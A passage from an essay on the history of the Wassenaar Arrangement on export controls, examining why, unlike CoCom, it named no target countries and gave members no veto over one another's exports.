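- whether the state produces or exports arms or industrial equipment;
- its non-proliferation policies, including adherence to the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to the guidelines of the groups that control related exports;
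- its adherence to "fully effective export controls".

These factors leave room for judgement, and a single participating state's objection could keep out a candidate that satisfied all of them. The document has no procedure for expelling a member. If consensus requires every member's agreement, as it appears to, a state could be expelled only with its own agreement.

### The first exchange and the first plenaries

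The Arms Control Association's *Wassenaar Members Review Data Exchange* dates the first information exchange to September 1996. Thirty of the thirty-three states submitted data on their arms transfers, but only half did so for dual-use goods. That looks like a poor start, but the timing may partly explain it. According to the official chronology, the new lists and the information exchange took effect on 1 November, so in September governments did not yet have to apply the lists on which the dual-use reports depended. American officials said that participation had improved greatly by the next exchange, on 31 March 1997.

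Section IX of the Initial Elements makes all the exchanged information confidential, and the participating states published no details of the March reports. The Initial Elements also provide for no public count of refusals or undercuts, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge how often a state licensed what another had refused. For CoCom in the mid-1970s, there is at least a count of refused requests.

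At the plenary of 12 and 13 December 1996, governments discussed the war in Afghanistan, where the UN Security Council had called on all states to stop supplying arms. The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) announced afterwards that no participating state transferred arms or ammunition to the warring parties, "as a matter of national policy". The governments had compared their separate policies and found that they matched, which is about as close to a joint embargo as national discretion allows. On Sudan, Lynn Davis, again speaking for the United States, said that American delegates had explained why they considered the country a threat and had encouraged the others to adopt Washington's policy of selling it no arms.

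Davis also gave an early example of how the consensus rule worked. In remarks printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Meeting* (1996), she said the United States had wanted much wider reporting on arms, but resistance from other countries had kept ground-to-air missiles out. All thirty-three states had to agree on each further step, a principle she said Washington had supported from the start. The Arms Control Association's *Divisions Still Impede Wassenaar Export Control Regime at Plenary* reports that disagreements still prevented any expansion of the reporting categories at the December 1997 plenary, and that members also failed to appoint a permanent head of the secretariat.

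Governments have since kept agreeing on revisions to the lists, most recently in 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission announced that it was updating the EU's control list to match those decisions and to include additional commitments that EU states had accepted within the arrangement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The separate mention of additional commitments suggests that some governments went further than all the participating states could agree to, but the Commission's reported announcement did not identify any change that a state had blocked.

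## Why the new arrangement had no named targets and no veto over exports

The Initial Elements leave out the two features that had made CoCom an embargo, its named targets and its veto over exports. The two omissions came about in different ways. Governments largely agreed that four countries should get no weapons, but declined to name them in the text. There was no such partial agreement on the veto, which the allies rejected in 1993 before going on to reject weaker versions of it.

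### The missing names

Russia, Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria had all been proscribed destinations under CoCom, but by July 1996 they were founding members of the new arrangement, so a list of targets could hardly include them. But the United States had four other countries in mind: Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

The list dates from the aftermath of the Gulf War. Lewis, who was one of the American negotiators, writes in *Multilateral Arms Transfer Restraint* that the administration of George H. W. Bush asked the Group of Seven industrial democracies to restrict sales of sensitive industrial equipment to these four states. The draft restrictions even covered hang gliders and inflatable boats, which terrorists might use. The talks were moving towards agreement when Bush left office. The Clinton administration combined them with another unfinished Bush project, on arms sales to the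 Middle East, and made the result its plan for replacing CoCom.

In practice the Americans got much of what they wanted. According to Lipson, the negotiators settled the membership criteria in September 1994, and one was a responsible export policy towards the four "pariah" countries. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, a speech in Washington a month after the declaration at The Hague, Davis (1996) called this a critical requirement that the United States had insisted on and would apply to new applicants. She said every participating country now had a national policy against supplying the four with arms, or with sensitive technology for military purposes. Yet the Initial Elements do not name the four, even among the factors for admitting members.

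Part of the explanation, according to Davis, is that the United States wanted governments to focus their exchange of information on unstable regions, but other participants raised political objections to "targeting" particular regions or countries. They settled on a worldwide exchange instead, which she presented as a gain because it would produce more information. Lewis writes more bluntly that many Europeans thought Washington was trying to extend its own embargo on Iran to everyone else.

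That suspicion fits the terms of the understanding, which covered technology only for military users. A European firm could keep selling advanced equipment to a civilian factory in Iran, and Davis admitted that the United States still had serious concerns about European high-technology sales to Iran. CoCom had controlled listed goods going to a proscribed destination, whoever the buyer was. If the new arrangement had named Iran as CoCom had named Poland, civilian sales would probably have come under pressure too. No European official is on record as giving this reason, so it remains an inference from what the Europeans accepted and refused.

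Naming target countries also carried a risk for Washington, because other governments would have had their own countries to add to the list. Russian negotiators asked why American arms for Saudi Arabia and Israel were any less destabilising than Russian arms for Iran, and Lewis says they tried several times to trade limits on one for limits on the other.

The omission probably mattered most for China. CoCom had treated it as a proscribed destination for four decades, but it was not among the four countries Washington wanted to target. Lewis reports that the allies saw China as a market and a possible member. American officials answered that they would admit China only if it limited its arms sales to buyers acceptable to Washington. The German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, led a large trade mission to China in the middle of the negotiations. Washington tolerated Russian arms sales to China to get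 Russia to stop selling to Iran.

In April 2000 Holum told the Senate that there was "broad agreement" on the four states. Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce, testified the same day. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (2000), his testimony, he described the understanding on dual-use sales to those states' military users as "increasingly under pressure". Because Davis, Holum and Reinsch were all defending an agreement that their own administration had negotiated, their admissions of weakness are more persuasive than their claims of success.

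### Old complaints about the veto

The allies were irritated by CoCom's procedures long before the Cold War ended. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 OTA study, collected the views of officials and businessmen in France, West Germany and Japan. French officials already wanted a loose organisation with general guidelines and no case-by-case discussion of licences. On how to protect France from the Russians, one of them said, "We want to be able to judge for ourselves." Seventeen years later, the Initial Elements gave France something very close to the organisation these officials had wanted.

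Some of the French complaints were commercial. French officials believed that a member country whose firms did not yet make a product would block other members' sales of it until those firms had caught up. They also thought that Washington used its control over re-exports of American parts to delay French sales and give American firms an advantage. West German officials were friendlier to CoCom and complained mostly about American delays and changes of mind. They cited President Carter's decision of July 1978 to refuse the American firm Sperry-Univac an export licence, which he reversed the following April. French officials also criticised that refusal, even though a French firm ended up with the contract, so their complaints cannot have been only about lost sales.

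OTA called its evidence "impressionistic" because nobody had drawn a proper sample, but the answers were very uniform. Resentment is only a partial explanation, because the same officials thought CoCom useful and their governments lived with the veto for another fourteen years. The embargo list could even benefit Japanese exporters, by giving Japan a polite excuse to refuse when a Communist neighbour wanted something with obvious military value.

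By 1993, the delays and the suspicions of American motives remained, but the allies got much less in return for putting up with them. Reinsch told the Senate that the military threat to European security, which had justified the veto, no longer existed.

### The proposals that failed

American officials first tried to keep CoCom's veto. In July 1993, according to Lewis, they met British, French and German officials to discuss a successor that would still have one. The British recommended closing CoCom at once without replacing it, and the Germans agreed. The French, who later became some of the firmest opponents of American plans, saved the idea of a successor by arguing that an abrupt end might leave gaps in the other control groups. They also warned the Americans not to ask for too much.

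The Americans came to a meeting in Bonn in September with a 17-page plan that kept CoCom's procedures. The German chairman asked each delegation for its view and got what Lewis calls "a resounding rejection". But the allies agreed to keep discussing some sort of new arrangement.

The United States then proposed prior review instead, under which governments would discuss a sale before it went ahead. It tried limiting the review to a few countries, then to "sensitive goods", and then to "very sensitive goods", but none of these versions passed. The sensitive and very sensitive lists in the Initial Elements are left over from these proposals. Lewis says they serve little purpose, which is too harsh, because governments do have to report each refusal of a sensitive item. But they report it after the decision, and the Americans had wanted to hear about approvals beforehand. By January 1996 Davis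 was admitting that the United States had "found itself alone" in supporting prior notification of transfers.

At the 2000 hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, Senator Joseph Lieberman asked whether anyone had tried to put a veto into the new arrangement. Holum said the United States had not actively proposed one because consultations had shown it to be hopeless. Reinsch agreed, but corrected himself a few minutes later, saying he had been advised that the United States had proposed a veto "repeatedly" and in various forms in 1993 and 1994, and that the allies had rejected it.

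The correction is more credible than the first answers because it matches Lewis's account of the plan and of the meeting where the allies rejected it. But both accounts come from Americans, and Lewis wrote his about a decade later to argue that no new agreement with Europe on arms sales would work, an argument that a story of stubborn allies would support.

### Who would veto whom?

Lewis writes that many governments feared that, under a veto or prior review, the United States could force them to stop a sale while they would have no such influence over American sales. Norway, for example, had failed to stop the United States from passing Norwegian-made anti-tank weapons to El Salvador, against Norwegian policy. The German foreign ministry, which had refused to let Leopard tanks go to Saudi Arabia, asked whether the United States would respect that refusal and sell the Saudis no tanks either.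 The United States answered that, because it had security commitments around the world, it sometimes had to supply arms even when other governments objected. Lewis, who was on the American side, concedes that this damaged the American case.

Reinsch conceded something similar when he told the Senate that other members would probably veto some American sales, and that he doubted Washington would want Russia judging its exports to partners in Asia or the Middle East. The allies expected the United States to use a veto to enforce its own sanctions on Iran, Cuba, India and Pakistan.

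The lack of named targets helps explain the lack of a veto. CoCom's veto had applied only to sales to communist countries, where the United States had few arms customers. If the new arrangement had covered arms sales worldwide without naming targets, the same veto could have blocked American sales to Israel, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. But this cannot be the main reason the veto failed, since the allies also rejected a review limited to a few countries.

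American officials also blamed the lack of a veto on the size of the membership. In a statement printed in USIS Washington File's *State Dept.'s Holum on Multilateral Export Controls* (2000), Holum said of a veto that "our allies simply would not agree to it". He added that consulting as many as 33 governments would slow American licensing badly, and that countries with less advanced industries should not decide what American firms could sell. The version on the committee's own website lacks this passage, though it does say that the allies opposed any CoCom-like regime outside the field of weapons of mass destruction. Lipson also thinks that the difficulty of reaching unanimity in a large group helps explain why there was no veto.

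The allies rejected the American plan in Bonn when CoCom still had seventeen members, before Russia or any other new state had joined the talks, so the larger membership was probably not the original reason for the lack of a veto. It did make the veto harder to bring back, and Russia's presence gave Washington its own reason to stop wanting one.

Hostility to the veto also doesn't explain why the governments refused milder rules. Several European proposals were modelled on the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their controls on missile exports. Its members cannot veto one another's sales, but they have a no-undercut rule, under which members refuse a sale that another has refused. Lewis points out that the European proposals left this rule out, and he calls them "somewhat disingenuous". His explanation for the difference is that almost nobody can defend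 selling parts to a nuclear weapons programme, whereas governments sell tanks and machine tools every day and regard the trade as legitimate.

### Cheating or harmonisation

Lipson uses the end of CoCom to test three theories of why states cooperate. The first, realism, explains cooperation by power. States band together against a common threat, or a dominant state makes them cooperate. Realism explains well why CoCom ended once the Soviet threat had gone. It explains less well why states then formed a successor, since its members could not agree on which states were a threat and its rules fell well short of what the most powerful member wanted.

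Lipson also considers a version of realism in which weaker states join an institution to gain a say over a stronger one. On that reading, the lack of a veto was a success for the smaller members, who had escaped American control. He objects that the United States could no longer punish states that stayed out. A simpler objection is that states that wanted a say over American exports should have wanted to keep the veto, which gave each of them one. They gave it up, presumably because they doubted that the United States would ever submit to it.

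The second theory, neoliberalism, treats cooperation as a bargain among self-interested states and uses game theory to describe their problem. Germany and the United States might both want to keep a machine tool from a weapons factory. If each would secretly like to make the sale while the other holds back, they face a cheating problem and need inspection and some penalty for breaking the deal. If each will gladly hold back as long as both follow the same rule, the difficulty is choosing the rule. Once they have chosen it, nobody gains by breaking it, so penalties would only cause offence.

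Lipson's best point is that the United States and the Europeans disagreed about which of these problems they had. The United States saw a danger of cheating and asked for monitoring and enforcement, while the Europeans thought policies needed harmonising and wanted a place to talk. This helps explain much of the negotiation, including why the Americans were attached to advance notice and the Europeans found it intrusive.

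It leaves out a third possibility, that the governments wanted different things, which the evidence on China supports better. A government that openly says it will sell to China is not cheating on a deal, because it never made one. Nor is it looking for a common rule, because it would rather sell alone than join the United States in refusing. The governments also wanted different things on civilian technology in Iran.

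Lipson finds bargaining theory too indeterminate and gives more weight to constructivism, the view that shared norms and identities shape what states want. He argues that by the 1990s governments thought a respectable institution should be open to any state that met its standards, and should judge states by their conduct rather than their membership of a bloc. He also cites the political scientist Michael Beck, who attributed Russia's early cooperation on export controls to a wish to belong to the West.

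Norms help explain why the arrangement had no named targets. The negotiators promised in December 1994 that it would be open and non-discriminatory, and an embargo on a fixed list of countries would have been hard to reconcile with that promise. But non-discrimination also suited governments whose firms were selling to Iran and China, and Lipson offers no case in which the norm prevailed over a conflicting commercial interest. The Russian example is weak too, because Russia kept its arms contracts with Iran. Norms of multilateral conduct cannot explain the missing veto, since Lipson himself classes CoCom, which had a veto, as a multilateral institution. He claims only that all three theories contribute something, but interests seem to explain nearly all of the veto's absence.

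### Did Washington wreck CoCom?

Frank Gaffney, who ran the Center for Security Policy, a Washington pressure group, rejected the officials' account altogether. In *No Way to Run an Export Control Policy* (Gaffney 2000), he accused the Clinton administration of a "deliberate 'take-down'" of CoCom. He argued that Clinton had filled key posts, especially in the Pentagon, with people hostile to export controls. He told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that if these appointees did ask the allies to keep the veto, nobody would have believed they meant it.

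He named no official, meeting or document. He also conceded that "the allies wanted it ended", which weakens his charge to one of half-hearted effort by Washington rather than demolition. The 17-page plan and the long series of fallback proposals are evidence against even that weaker charge. Some of what Lewis reports does support the milder complaint that Washington negotiated badly. American departments quarrelled over how much data on US arms sales to share, and the allies knew it, so the American demand for openness looked hypocritical. The United States also agreed to move the talks on conventional arms into the small group of large exporters, which excluded its best supporters.

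Gaffney was campaigning that week against a bill to renew the American export control law. He said the bill would give the Commerce Department almost sole authority over the control list. Reinsch ran export controls at Commerce. Each therefore had a stake in how the senators understood the end of CoCom.

The hearing's most concrete dispute was about machine tools for China. Reinsch said that in recent years the United States had approved only two sales of five-axis machines, which can cut complicated shapes, while its Wassenaar partners had approved more than twenty. A column in American Machinist, with a contact address at the machine-tool makers' trade association, claimed that in the mid to late 1990s Washington refused nearly half of the licence applications for Chinese buyers, while European applicants almost always succeeded. The column gives no source for these rates, and Reinsch gave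 the number of approvals but not of applications. Still, both accounts suggest that Washington was stricter than its partners, and Reinsch admitted that American requests to the Europeans not to sell had achieved little.

Gaffney could take such figures as proof that losing the veto had done harm. The trade association used its figures to argue that American controls were causing US companies to lose the Chinese market to European competitors, with no gain in security. Neither side could show that CoCom would have stopped the sales had it survived, because its members had been relaxing their rules for China since 1985.

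Hadley (2000), a Pentagon official under Bush who had since worked on export controls as a private lawyer, partly blamed the allies. He thought they saw the spread of dangerous weapons as a remote and mainly American problem. He also thought Washington had spent too little time persuading them, and that it needed agreement about the threat from Iran before it could get agreement about licences.

Even people who wanted a tougher body seldom asked for the old veto. Sokolski (1994), who had handled proliferation policy at the Pentagon, wrote *Proliferation* in the month that CoCom closed. He urged Washington to insist on naming the four pariah states. He also wanted a no-undercut rule and advance notice of important shipments to the Middle East, South Asia and China, but he did not recommend a veto for the new organisation. Gaffney did want one, as long as Russia had no part in it. But he suggested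 modelling a new body without Russia and China on the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons materials and, as Reinsch pointed out, has no veto over exports.

In October 1999 Congress set up a study group to design a "COCOM-like agreement". According to the summary of its findings in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Congressional Study Group Report on Export Controls* (2001), the group proposed keeping the Wassenaar Arrangement and adding a smaller framework for close allies. These allies would place identical, strict controls on exports of the most sensitive technologies to outsiders, and in return would trade more freely among themselves. Each member would write the commitments into its own law. The summary contains no proposal for a veto over individual sales, and it recommends basing controls on the technology to get around disagreements over foreign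 policy.

Those disagreements extended to the machines that make computer chips. Reinsch told the senators that Japan, the Netherlands and Germany had said they would sell this equipment to China even if the United States would not. In one case Japan approved a joint venture using the most advanced equipment while Washington was still debating whether American firms could apply for a licence. Twenty-six years later Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, still urged the United States to rally its partners to keep such equipment from strengthening China's military.
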